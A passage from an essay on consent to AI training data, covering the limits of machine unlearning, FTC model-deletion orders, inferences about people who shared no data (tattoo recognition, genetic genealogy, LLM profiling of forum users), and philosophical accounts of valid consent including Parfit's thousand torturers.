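Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and alters its parameters. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the text becomes less likely, while ordinary training on other material tries to preserve the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues quote a standard definition of success, which borrows its form from differential privacy. For every set R of possible models, it requires that

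Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are small enough, no test can reliably tell the unlearned model from one that never saw Ana's posts.

If the developer had trained the original model with a small ε for all of Ana's text together, that model would already satisfy this definition, and the developer could honour her request by doing nothing. Deleting a person's text from a model matters only to the extent that the text changed the model, so a right to withdraw is most useful when the model has memorised the text.

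Methods for large language models rarely come with a proof that they meet the definition, so researchers judge them by questioning the altered model. The results have been discouraging:

- Facts that seem to have gone can return when somebody rewords the question, according to Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They add that the usual tests miss this, and miss damage to unrelated knowledge as well.
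- The alteration may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing the fact, as *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes. The problem is worst for people and other entities, because so many facts about them are connected.
- Knowledge close to the target can suffer badly while scores on general tests stay high, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, trace such damage to the blurred boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep.

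A chatbot may also draw on stored memories and linked documents. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing the model alone cannot show that information is gone from these sources, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

Companies can instead leave the text in the model and stop the model from showing it, through further training or a filter on the output. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and insist that it does not replace removal. A filter that blocks Ana's phone number needs some record of the number. Suppression through training can also wear off. Liu and colleagues found that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reproduced up to 92% of a book by their five-word measure, including one run of 2,680 words. Training it to follow instructions cut the score to between 10% and 25%, and further training on Haruki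 Murakami's novels brought it back to between 50% and 80%. Their measure inflates all these figures, but the drop and recovery would still be hard to explain if instruction training had erased the books.

### Why the knowledge survives

Perfect removal may still leave Ana dissatisfied. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a dataset of shapes from which somebody asks to remove two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because it has learned from the many other circles in the data, but it misclassifies the star, because few other stars remain. They propose calling the removal of particular examples "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for the removal of a whole pattern, such as the ability to recognise circles.

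A contributor can ask for untraining, which removes the influence of specific examples on a model, because those examples are their own. Unlearning the pattern would also remove what the model learned from other contributors, who may have been happy to supply their examples.

The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on set terms. The data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw him because people had shared their own photographs of the character, some probably taken at Disney's parks. Disney's refusal therefore kept its own pictures out of the training data without preventing the model from learning the character. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted to be certain of removing Mickey Mouse might have to remove other cartoon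 mice too.

### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can avoid these difficulties by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first did this in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). It ordered the deletion of any algorithms derived even partly from data that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had illegally collected from Facebook users.

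The better-known case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users, who could not turn it off, and kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and, within 90 days, to destroy any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" the improperly collected data. According to the law firm Weil's summary, the final order also required the company to get people's affirmative consent before using their biometric information to develop face recognition.

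This remedy went further than any deletion request. It removed what the models had learned about faces in general, along with anything they had kept of one user's face. A regulator imposed it on behalf of all the users, and no single user's withdrawal could have produced it.

The same order seems unlikely to work for a foundation model. Everalbum built its product from one set of users' uploads. Under the phrase "in whole or in part", a developer would have to delete a model trained on billions of documents because of one unlawful item. Bogen and colleagues think that erasing an entire model because one person asked would be an extreme reading of the EU's right to erasure. Deleting a model also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025 alone.

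The FTC may be growing less willing to order companies to delete data and algorithms. Commissioner Mark Meador said in 2026 that people regard this remedy as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360, although he added that all options remained available.

### What there is to permit or refuse

When a model can reproduce something of Ana's, it is clear what her permission covers. If the model outputs her signature and phone number, she can point to the text, a developer can test for it, and a model retrained without any copy of it would almost certainly no longer reproduce it. The same is true of a novelist whose book Llama has memorised. In both cases, permission resembles permission to reprint, and a refusal protects the person's material if the developer honours it in full.

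Her account of the flood, which two other people also described, falls somewhere in between.

Very little in the model can be traced to the rest of her 500 posts. No deletion method would remove her contribution to the model's forum English, because nobody can identify it. She could still object to the developer copying the posts, or to how people use the model.

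## What one person's data reveals about others

The insurer that charges every smoker more after a survey of 1,000 people is a simple example of premise 4, the claim that a model also affects people who contributed no data. Salomé Viljoen has given one of the fullest accounts of why this happens so often.

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) argues that large technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and then apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant feature. This creates two kinds of relation. A vertical relation links a person to the organisation that collects their data. Privacy notices, terms of service and consent forms all concern this relation. A horizontal relation links people who share a feature, such as an illness or a shopping habit. An organisation can use data about some of them to make decisions about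 the others, who may never have met them. Viljoen criticises the law for regulating vertical relations in detail while barely addressing horizontal ones.

### Adam and Ben

Viljoen's main example is based on a real project. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI was evaluating software that recognises tattoos. The bureau had given 19 companies and academic groups thousands of tattoo images, collected from prisoners and arrested people, to develop tools for identifying individuals and spotting signs of gang membership. Viljoen imagines a company called TattooView AI that sells such a tool to the police. Adam's tattoo is in the company's data. Ben has the same tattoo, and officers using the tool detain him as a suspected gang member.

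In one version of the story, the authorities photographed Adam's tattoo while he was in custody. He had no say and may dislike the purpose. A strong legal right to refuse would probably help both men, because Adam would refuse and the company could not then use his picture against Ben.

In the other version, TattooView AI buys TattooID, a social platform where enthusiasts share pictures of their tattoos. Adam, who has left his gang and regrets joining it, voluntarily uploads pictures of his tattoos and labels them as gang tattoos because he hopes they will help identify other members. Even if lawmakers gave him a right to be asked, a right to delete and a right to payment, he would still say yes, and the police would still detain Ben.

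The first version makes individual rights look a little more effective than they are. Viljoen herself says that horizontal relations connect groups, so Ben is exposed to everyone with that tattoo who has shared a picture of it. Adam's refusal protects him only if the others refuse too, which is likely among prisoners and unlikely on a website for tattoo enthusiasts. The right helped Ben because nearly everyone who held it shared his interest. Ari Waldman, who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that Ben's interest is the same whoever uploaded the picture. No agreement between a platform and its users represents that interest.

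### The few who agree

When a very few people willingly disclose something about themselves, a company may be able to infer it about the many others who share their more visible traits. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*.

The American retailer Target, for example, wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A small number had in effect told the company by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts identified the buying habits that set those women apart, then searched for the same habits in the records of other customers, who had given Target only a shopping history.

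Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that one person's refusal to share data protects that person less as the people who agree become a more representative sample. Once the sample is representative enough, a company can estimate what it wants to know about the people who refused without their data. Opinion polls work on the same principle, using a thousand or so respondents to estimate the views of a whole country.

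The sample has to be representative, though. If the people who agree differ from the people who refuse, the pattern will fit the refusers badly. A group that refuses together can therefore make itself harder to predict. This doesn't always help the group, since a company might apply the pattern to them anyway and make more mistakes about them.

### Two sisters and a data buyer

Suppose a company wants to know how likely each of two sisters, Lea and Mia, is to develop a disease. Risk scores across the population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The sisters' scores have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly.

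Before either sister reveals her score, the company's best guess for Lea is 100, and it can be 95% sure that her score lies between about 71 and 129. Mia then reveals that she scored 130, 30 points above average. The best guess for Lea rises by 0.8 × 30, to 124. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, falls by 64%, from 225 to 225 × (1 − 0.8²), or 81. The standard deviation is now 9, so the company can be 95% sure that Lea's score lies between about 106 and 142.

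The share of the variance removed is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%. Weak correlations add up, however. If ten people's scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with Lea's and with one another's, and all ten people reveal their scores, the company removes 24.3% of the variance. If one of the ten refuses, it still removes 23.8%.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how such leaks affect the price of data. In the model, a person's data is a noisy measurement of the trait. With the simplest settings and a correlation of 0.8 between Lea's and Mia's traits, Lea's own data would remove half of the uncertainty about her, and Mia's data alone would remove 32%.

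Suppose that removing all uncertainty about one sister's score is worth $100 to the company, and removing part of it is worth a proportional amount. Mia would pay $50 to keep her score private, and Lea would pay $1,000. Mia sells her data for $25. The company gets $50 worth of information about Mia and $32 worth about Lea, who loses $320 worth of privacy in a sale she had no part in.

The price also falls for people who do sell. Suppose instead that each sister values her privacy at $200, so selling would destroy more value than it creates. If neither had leaked anything about the other, each would want $100 for her data. The company offers both of them $55.

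| What the sisters do | Uncertainty about Lea removed | Lea's loss of privacy | Payment to Lea | Lea's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sells | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only Mia sells | 32% | $64 | $0 | −$64 |
| Both sell | 59.5% | $119 | $55 | −$64 |

Once one sister has sold her data, the other loses $64 worth of privacy whether she accepts or refuses. The company pays $110 in total for information worth $119 to it, and the sisters lose $238 worth of privacy. If the correlation were above about 0.85, the company would pay less for both sisters' data than for one sister's alone.

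Some economists have taken people's willingness to hand over their data for little or nothing as a sign that they care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest instead that secrecy has already lost most of its value to each person because of what others have shared, so someone's consent may show only that other people consented earlier.

At $55 each, refusing together is just as stable as selling together and leaves both sisters better off, so the result depends on the model's assumption that the company can steer them to the outcome it prefers. That assumption is more plausible for millions of strangers, who can't talk it over as two sisters could. If both sisters valued their privacy at less than the company valued the information, the sale would be efficient despite the leaks, although the company would take more of the gain. The model also describes platforms that buy data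 from their own users, whereas a developer who scrapes the web usually pays nobody. Its assumption that people's data is correlated is realistic, though, and DNA is the clearest example.

### Finding people through their cousins

*My sister's keeper?* (Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2008) reports how accurately one sibling's genetic test predicts another's. At about 450,000 positions in the genome where the tested sibling had two copies of the common variant, the prediction was correct 91.9% of the time.

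Much of the accuracy in predicting a person's genetic variants comes from data on strangers. If the rare variant at some position makes up 10% of copies in a population, 81% of people have two copies of the common one, so guessing that result for anyone would be right 81% of the time. Under the ordinary rules of inheritance, knowing that a sibling has two common copies raises this to about 90%. Someone whose whole family refused testing would still be fairly predictable at such positions.

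Police use relatives' DNA to identify people. In 2018, investigators looking for the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer and rapist in California, used DNA from a crime scene to produce the kind of genetic profile that ancestry companies sell. They formatted it like a customer's file and uploaded it to GEDmatch, a website where people compare their results to find relatives. The site looks for long stretches of identical DNA, which two people usually share because they inherited them from the same ancestor. It found a distant cousin of the killer. Five genealogists spent four months on the killer's family tree before they reached a suspect, and an ordinary forensic test confirmed the match.

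Using the DNA of 1.28 million customers, Erlich, Shor and colleagues projected in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018) that about 60% of DNA database searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. (Third cousins share great-great-grandparents.) According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Genealogy Websites Make It Easier to Catch Killers*, their model also implied that a database covering only 2% of a population would include such a relative for nearly 99% of that population.

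A DNA match to a third cousin does not identify a person by itself. *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches*, an earlier version of the paper, estimates that such a match leaves about 850 possible relatives. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles excludes 57% of them. An age estimate within a ten-year range excludes 91% of the rest and leaves about 33 people, and knowing the person's sex leaves 16 or 17. With an exact year of birth, the list shrinks to one or two.

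By 2025 about 53 million people had made their DNA available for matching at five large companies, and investigators had publicly credited genetic genealogy with solving more than 1,600 cases, according to Tjader, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs*. Police cannot search the data of most of those customers. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* explains that only two consumer databases, GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA, allow police searches, and both let customers opt in. This is a very careful consent rule for customers, but the customer who opts in is not the person the police are looking for, and nobody asks the other relatives on the tree. Viljoen states the general rule this breaks in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*: "I cannot consent on behalf of another".

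Relatives who are not suspects have a stronger privacy complaint than the murderer, because police sometimes test their DNA to narrow the search. In most American jurisdictions officers may do this secretly and without a warrant, for instance by taking something a relative has thrown away. Tjader and colleagues asked 1,123 American adults to choose between imaginary police programmes. How the police obtained relatives' DNA accounted for 33% of the influence on their choices, and the privacy of the databases' own customers for 1%. In separate questions, however, 79% wanted customers protected too. Respondents broadly supported the technique, and only 5% of the main sample said the police should never use it to solve crimes.

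### Guessing from what people write

Language models can exploit much looser resemblances, between strangers who write about the same things. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, worked out that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. It could do so because it had learned about Melbourne's hook turns from other people's writing.

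The researchers gave nine models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer eight traits, including age, income, occupation and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. Such traits can help identify a person, since earlier research found that location, sex and date of birth together are enough to single out half of the US population.

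"Right" here means that the model agreed with the researchers, who had read the profiles and labelled the traits themselves, sometimes with the help of a search engine. The study therefore did not check the models' answers against the users' actual lives. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the risk is not unique to models, because they only speed up what people can already do. But Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and in a 240th of the time. At that price, somebody might profile every member of a forum, which few people would pay an investigator to do.

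The models could have memorised facts about these users instead of inferring them. Staab and colleagues checked for memorised text and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. Later work rules out memorisation more firmly by using invented people. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three profiling programs, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on comments attributed to 269 fictional authors, and the programs got between 87% and 89% of the traits right. But language models wrote those comments, as *SPARC* (2026) explains, which may have made the clues easier for another model to recognise.

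Real people were somewhat harder to profile. On 208 Reddit users with about 94,000 comments, Khan and colleagues' program got age right for 81% and sex for 88.5%, although guessing would get sex right about half the time. Another program, AutoProfiler, had scored 85–92% in its developers' own tests, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). In this test, it finished profiling only 144 of the 208 users and failed mostly on those with long histories. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better.

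These cases fit premise 4 imperfectly, because the people the models profiled did contribute their own comments. This technique can't profile someone who has never written anything online, though one based on purchases or relatives' data might. But refusing to let a developer train on those comments would not have protected the people who wrote them. If Ana keeps all 500 of her posts out of every training set, a landlord can still paste them into a chatbot and ask how much she earns.

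Ana can make her posts less revealing by deleting or rewording some of them. For a typical Reddit user, Khan and colleagues' program cited only about 3% of the person's comments as evidence for a trait, which would be about 15 of Ana's posts. Deleting the cited comments reduced the program's success much more than deleting the same number at random. The program could therefore show Ana which posts to reword. Software that only removes names and places is less useful. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer location and age from the remaining text, using clues such as local slang.

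### Where the wrong lies

It's hard to deny that inferences extend to people who contributed no data, but critics of premise 4 can still deny that this wrongs those people. The computer scientists who developed differential privacy generally take that view, on the grounds that a conclusion does not breach your privacy if it would have been the same without your data.

Viljoen doesn't treat every inference as a wrong either. She contrasts data about pregnancy with data about "redheads who like cats". A company can use both to sort strangers into groups, but redheads who like cats have no history of being mistreated as a group. On her account, an inference is wrong when it creates or deepens unequal relations between groups. Premise 4 therefore shows only that there is an effect, and a critic of AI training has to show separately that the effect is unjust.

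Viljoen's example of a woman called Amy shows how that might be done. Amy's employer finds out that she is in the first three months of pregnancy. It may have obtained her records from a fertility-tracking app, or bought a prediction that she is 95% likely to be pregnant, based on features she shares with other pregnant women. Viljoen argues that Amy has the same interest in keeping the secret in either case. This seems right, and a more accurate prediction would not help. Five in every hundred women with a 95% score are not pregnant, and the employer may treat them as if they were. Perfect accuracy would prevent those errors, but it would also let the employer find every pregnant woman it wanted to avoid promoting.

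Amy has a complaint against her employer, but it's less obvious that she has one against whoever first noticed the pattern. If the wrong is the later decision, other laws can deal with it without anyone having to consent to the training. American employment law forbids firing a woman because she is pregnant, however the employer found out. A court can ask whether a matching tattoo was a good enough reason to detain Ben, whoever supplied the pictures. Tjader and colleagues note that Maryland bars police from secretly collecting the DNA of a suspect's relative who has already declined to give it. Rules like these protect the person the decision affects, which Adam's consent cannot do.

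They work less well when the decision is hard to see. A woman whom her employer quietly passes over for promotion may never learn why. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar gap in data protection. Alice shares health data from a wearable device, and a model trained on it finds a raised cancer risk in her postcode. Her neighbour Bob may then face closer checks from an insurer. Bob never dealt with the device company, so it sends him no notice, and in practice he can use his rights only once some organisation has identified him. (How far the law treats an inference as the person's own data is a question for data protection.)

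Some inferences also do harm before anyone makes a decision based on them. A person hiding from a stalker is harmed as soon as the stalker learns which city they live in. Even then, the wrong is in using the model to infer the city from that person's posts. Knowing that hook turns are common in Melbourne is harmless, and it is useful to a tourist driving there.

TattooView AI's tool has little purpose except to pick out people like Ben, so he has good reason to object to building it at all. A foundation model has no such single purpose, so Premise 4 gives non-contributors a stronger case against particular uses of the model than against its training.

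### A veto for everyone affected

Requiring consent from everyone the data reveals something about could give hundreds of relatives a veto over one person's decision to take a DNA test. Viljoen raises the same difficulty over pregnancy. A ban on collecting data about early pregnancy might protect Amy, but it would also stop other women from sharing theirs with an app they find useful. Adam also has a reason to want to speak about his past. Letting only contributors decide leaves Ben without a say, but if everyone affected had to agree, almost nobody could share anything. Viljoen concludes that public institutions should weigh such interests against each other.

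She would still give people the right to object when someone uses data gathered to study a population to single them out or re-identify them, and the right to control unique biometric identifiers that organisations use to recognise them. Barocas and Nissenbaum also think consent has a role, but they object to relying on it alone to protect privacy. They draw a comparison with medicine, where reviewers must judge a risky study acceptable before any patient sees a consent form.

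The rights Viljoen keeps cover uses of data that can be traced to one person. For example, a template of Ana's voice is used to recognise Ana, and she can refuse it without deciding anything for anyone else.

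## What makes consent valid, and whether a tiny contribution needs it

Even when Ana is deciding only for herself, her agreement may not be valid. Most of the critics' other premises concern her refusal, but in premise 5 they argue that consent to training a foundation model cannot be specific, informed or open to withdrawal, as valid consent must be.

### What consent does

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. The philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this "moral magic" and observes, in a passage quoted in Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024), that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". According to the philosopher O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the traditional explanation is that people who consent to how others treat them authorise that treatment, so it does not override their status as agents who make their own choices.

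Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, describe consent as a way to waive particular rights and duties. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the surgeon's duty not to cut them, but only for that operation. *Advance research directives* points out that the agreement also affects third parties, since a bystander no longer has any duty or right to stop the surgeon. On this view, people need consent only where there is a right to waive. For example, nobody needs Ana's permission to notice that it is raining in her village. A developer might therefore answer premise 5 by saying that learning from 500 forum posts infringes none of her rights.

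Notice can resemble consent, but it only gives people information. A sign about security cameras does not show that passers-by agree to being filmed. Susser (2019) argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that such disclosures are still valuable even where consent frameworks are not. In the United States, for example, the FTC has taken action against companies that broke the promises in their privacy notices.

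Acquiescence is going along with something. O'Neill describes patients who accept treatment because they are too weary or unconfident to argue, or because they wrongly believe they have no other option. Failing to object may mean even less, because the person may not have known there was anything to object to.

A licence can exist without the consent of the person it affects. Ana's forum may have got a licence to her posts through terms she never read, and a publisher that owns the rights to a novel may license it against the novelist's wishes.

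Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. In the first, a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by others. In the second, a person satisfies the rules of a hospital or a legal system, usually by signing a form. A person can satisfy those rules without authorising anything in the first sense.

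The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and it lets people withdraw consent at any time.

### Whether anyone reads the notice

People who accept online terms rarely know what the terms say. Solove cites a study in which only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Another study found that making people click an "I agree" box next to the terms raised readership by only 1%. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year, or five working weeks. The notices they studied averaged 2,514 words. Ten years later, the average for the twenty most-used apps was 3,964.

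Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people privacy notices of varying simplicity and found that simpler wording had essentially no effect on what they understood or were willing to disclose. In a Pew survey, 52% wrongly thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

Barocas and Nissenbaum call the underlying difficulty the transparency paradox. A notice cannot be both simple and faithful, because the details that matter would confuse even sophisticated readers. Ana could understand "we use your posts to improve our services", but that sentence leaves out what she might object to. A faithful notice would have to cover the other datasets, the companies that may adapt the model and the chance that the model repeats her words.

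With a foundation model, some of the facts relevant to consent do not exist yet when people are asked for it. No notice in 2009 could have told Ana about chatbots, and today's developers cannot list the uses that other firms will find for their models. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), an article on a platform for sharing AI models, adds that developers sometimes cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This need not invalidate consent, because patients can validly agree to take a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that trials have established its risks.

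Valid consent also can't require complete understanding, or hardly anyone could agree to surgery. A developer could tell Ana that it will copy her posts, that they will probably have very little effect, that the model might reproduce some of them, that removing them later may be impossible, and that other people will use the model for purposes nobody can list. She could understand all of that. The problem is that the last item has no definite content for her to agree to.

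### A post from 2009

O'Neill argues that people always consent to an act under a particular description. Their consent does not automatically extend to the act's consequences, or even to closely related descriptions of it. A patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody has explained what a positive result would mean.

Suppose Ana wrote one of her posts in 2009 and agreed that strangers could read it. Because the page was public, a program could copy it too, but it doesn't follow that she agreed to the copying, let alone to AI training.

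People's data can be used in ways they did not expect. *Context, Consent, and Control* (Salvaggio, 2024) describes a San Francisco laundromat that streamed live video of its premises. Stanford researchers turned the footage into a dataset, and Chinese military researchers used it to study how people walk. Their analysis became part of a system for identifying members of the Uyghur minority. Stanford withdrew the dataset, but by then others had built the technology. Even customers who knew about the camera had not agreed to these uses.

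The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, interprets the GDPR as requiring a separate opt-in for each purpose. A developer could truthfully give "training a general-purpose model" as its purpose, but Ana would learn almost nothing from that about what the model will do.

Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. But a surgical operation has a fixed aim even if the consent form omits many details, whereas consent to training a foundation model leaves the aim open.

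The requirement that consent be freely given is easier to meet. Under the Board's guidance, consent is invalid if people feel compelled to give it or suffer for refusing. This rules out most consent that employees give their employers. Solove complains that the GDPR addresses such pressure for a few vulnerable groups and ignores it for everyone else. Hugging Face recounts that in 2019 the German competition authority found Facebook had abused its dominant position by forcing users to accept extensive data collection. If Ana had to accept her forum's terms or lose touch with her neighbours, her acceptance wasn't very free either. But a developer can ask about training separately and let her keep her account whatever she answers, which would make her answer freer than most consent online.

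Ana must also express her agreement. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, and a box the company ticked in advance does not qualify. Opt-out systems do not have this condition. Publishing a post is an affirmative act, but it expresses a wish to be read, not agreement to AI training. Even a click on "accept" may not show agreement. Solove argues that people accept cookies mainly to make the banner go away, and that the recorded click may embolden the company to do more with their data.

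Her holiday photo fails this test for a simpler reason, since Ana cannot agree on her friends' behalf.

### Taking agreement back

People validly agree to many things they cannot undo, such as donating a kidney or giving an interview to a newspaper. The difficulty of removing data from a trained model therefore does not seem to be a fatal objection to consent, though critics often treat it as one. If a developer tells Ana that she can keep her posts out of future models but not the current one, she can take that into account before she answers.

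The kidney donor, however, has spoken to doctors and knows what the operation is for. Solove values the right to withdraw as a backstop for dubious consent, because it always leaves people a way out. Contributors who understood less at the start need that right more, so the weakness of unlearning matters most where consent was poorly informed and open-ended, as consent to training usually is.

Children depend on this right even more. Suppose Ana's photo, also from 2009, shows a friend's daughter, then aged six. A parent could have agreed for her, as parents do under American law when websites collect young children's data. The parent's decision protects the child until she can decide for herself, but she is now 23 and may disagree with it. Salvaggio notes that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images and captions used to train AI, includes pictures of children along with details that could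 identify them.

The dead cannot give or withdraw consent. The GDPR does not protect their data, although EU countries may make their own rules. Copyright generally lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so the heirs of a forum member who died in 2012 can still license that person's posts, but their permission is weak evidence of what the dead person wanted. If using someone's writing always required their own consent, nobody could train AI on the work of people who died before anyone thought of asking. Few critics would go that far, so most need another account of what makes such uses acceptable.

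### Murky consent

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that consent to the use of personal data is often not meaningful, but that letting the law decide for people denies them even more freedom, such as the freedom to trade their data for discounts. Solove calls this the consent dilemma.

*Murky Consent* is Solove's later attempt to escape it. The law usually treats consent as either present or absent, and once it is present, the company gains wide powers. Solove would have the law accept that most privacy consent is largely a fiction and make it worth correspondingly less. Such "murky" consent would give only a limited licence, subject to four duties:

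- Obtain consent appropriately. A company would need stronger evidence of agreement for riskier uses and could not use trickery.
- Respect reasonable expectations. Consent would not cover a use that people could not reasonably expect.
- Be loyal. The company would have to put people's interests before its own.
- Avoid unreasonable risk, both to the people who consented and to society.

The second duty applies directly to AI training. Under many privacy laws, Solove says, a company that wants to train on its users' data can add a sentence to its privacy notice or ask people to accept a new disclosure. Under this proposal, neither would be enough if users could not reasonably have expected the training. That would protect Ana's 2009 post well. It might give less protection to a post she writes today, since most people now know that developers train on public text, and a practice could become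 lawful just because it is widely known. Solove would probably answer that reasonable expectations rest on an ideal of social norms, not on what people actually predict, but regulators would have to apply that distinction strictly.

Unlike ordinary consent rules, the fourth duty also covers harm to people who never consented, so murky consent would answer part of premise 4 as well. But the duties would then provide most of the protection, and Ana's click would do little more than trigger them. The proposal also doesn't clearly apply to a developer that scrapes the web without asking anyone and relies on a legal ground other than consent.

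### Agreeing to a system

Medical researchers faced the problem of unforeseeable uses before AI developers did. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet, so many ask for broad consent, in which the donor agrees to a field of research and to the rules for access. A committee then applies those rules to each later request.

O'Neill suggested something similar for genetic databases in 2001. The public would consent to the system for collecting and using data, and individuals would then give a more limited consent to particular uses within it. Iceland's deCODE project, which linked health, genetic and family records, followed a two-stage process like this, although critics objected to how it carried out the public stage. O'Neill adds the demanding condition that people must have simple ways to check that their data is being handled as they agreed.

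Members of the public may accept less detail than philosophers ask for. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026) asked people to judge a fictional donor called Jane. On average, they rated her consent at 6.49 when she had received specific information about the research and at 5.79 when she had received only broad information. The researchers counted both as sufficient. However much Jane had been told, whether the research respected her wishes about her eggs was critical to how people judged the process. Opinions cannot settle whether consent is valid, but these suggest donors may care more about having their conditions kept than about receiving more detail.

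Some public health work goes ahead without individual consent. Health agencies can compare the genes of HIV from different patients to trace how the virus spreads. An ethicist interviewed for *Consent in the practice of molecular HIV epidemiology* thought doing this without consent was acceptable in principle if officials had weighed the risks and benefits adequately. The ethicist said that asking every patient to judge a nationwide programme would put "too much onus on the individual". Other interviewees were less sure.

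Broad consent can also go wrong. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research, and scientists later used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry.

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* explains why such surprises are becoming more likely. Older medical AI needed labelled examples, so recordings of epileptic seizures led to software for detecting seizures. This kept the use of the data close to what patients had expected. A brain foundation model learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting missing stretches, and can combine data from hospitals, universities and consumer headbands. University researchers might train one for diagnosis and publish it. A surveillance firm might then adapt it to monitor office workers' stress, a use that neither the patients nor the researchers would have agreed to.

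The paper proposes interim rules. New consent forms should mention general-purpose training and possible commercial uses outside medicine. Developers should check the terms of old datasets and leave out any whose terms were written without such training in mind, unless they have further authorisation or a strong justification. Where a model combines several datasets, the strictest terms should apply.

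Broad consent weakens premise 5, because it shows that people can sensibly agree to uses nobody has specified yet. But broad consent works only if somebody can refuse bad uses later. No committee reviews what people do with a model trained on the open web, and no committee could do so once a developer has published the weights.

### A thousand torturers

A developer could accept all of this and still say that Ana's consent was unnecessary because her 500 posts made almost no difference to the model.

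Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a thought experiment that challenges this kind of reasoning. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each already in mild pain. At first, each torturer takes one victim and turns a dial a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference from any single turn, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns all thousand dials by one step. Every dial still moves a thousand steps and the victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

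The new method does not make the torturers innocent. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A New Statesman article illustrates the same puzzle with someone tempted to walk across a lawn, who would make no visible difference to the grass.

So a person may still have a claim even if her data made no difference. The developer's position is also weaker than that of Parfit's torturers, because each of them presses only one button, while the developer collects all 2 billion documents itself. It is more like a single torturer who turns one dial a thousand times and defends each turn separately.

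Parfit's argument could also apply to contributors who consent. If TattooView AI's tool harms people like Ben, each enthusiast who uploads a tattoo for it adds an imperceptible amount to that harm.

The same chapter warns against ignoring very small chances when an act affects very many people. Suppose each of the 2 billion documents had a one-in-a-million chance of leading the model to reveal somebody's private details. Each contributor would face little risk, but the developer should expect about 2,000 leaks.

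Philosophers disagree about whether a harm that nobody can perceive is a harm at all. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) lists this question among Parfit's concerns, and *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raises it about the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, which allegedly left many people with slight, painless damage. These disasters resemble AI training more closely than Parfit's torture case does in one respect, because a single source affects many people a little. Most contributors to a foundation model end up with no effect they could notice, whereas each of Parfit's victims ends up in agony.

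### Whether there is any harm to add up

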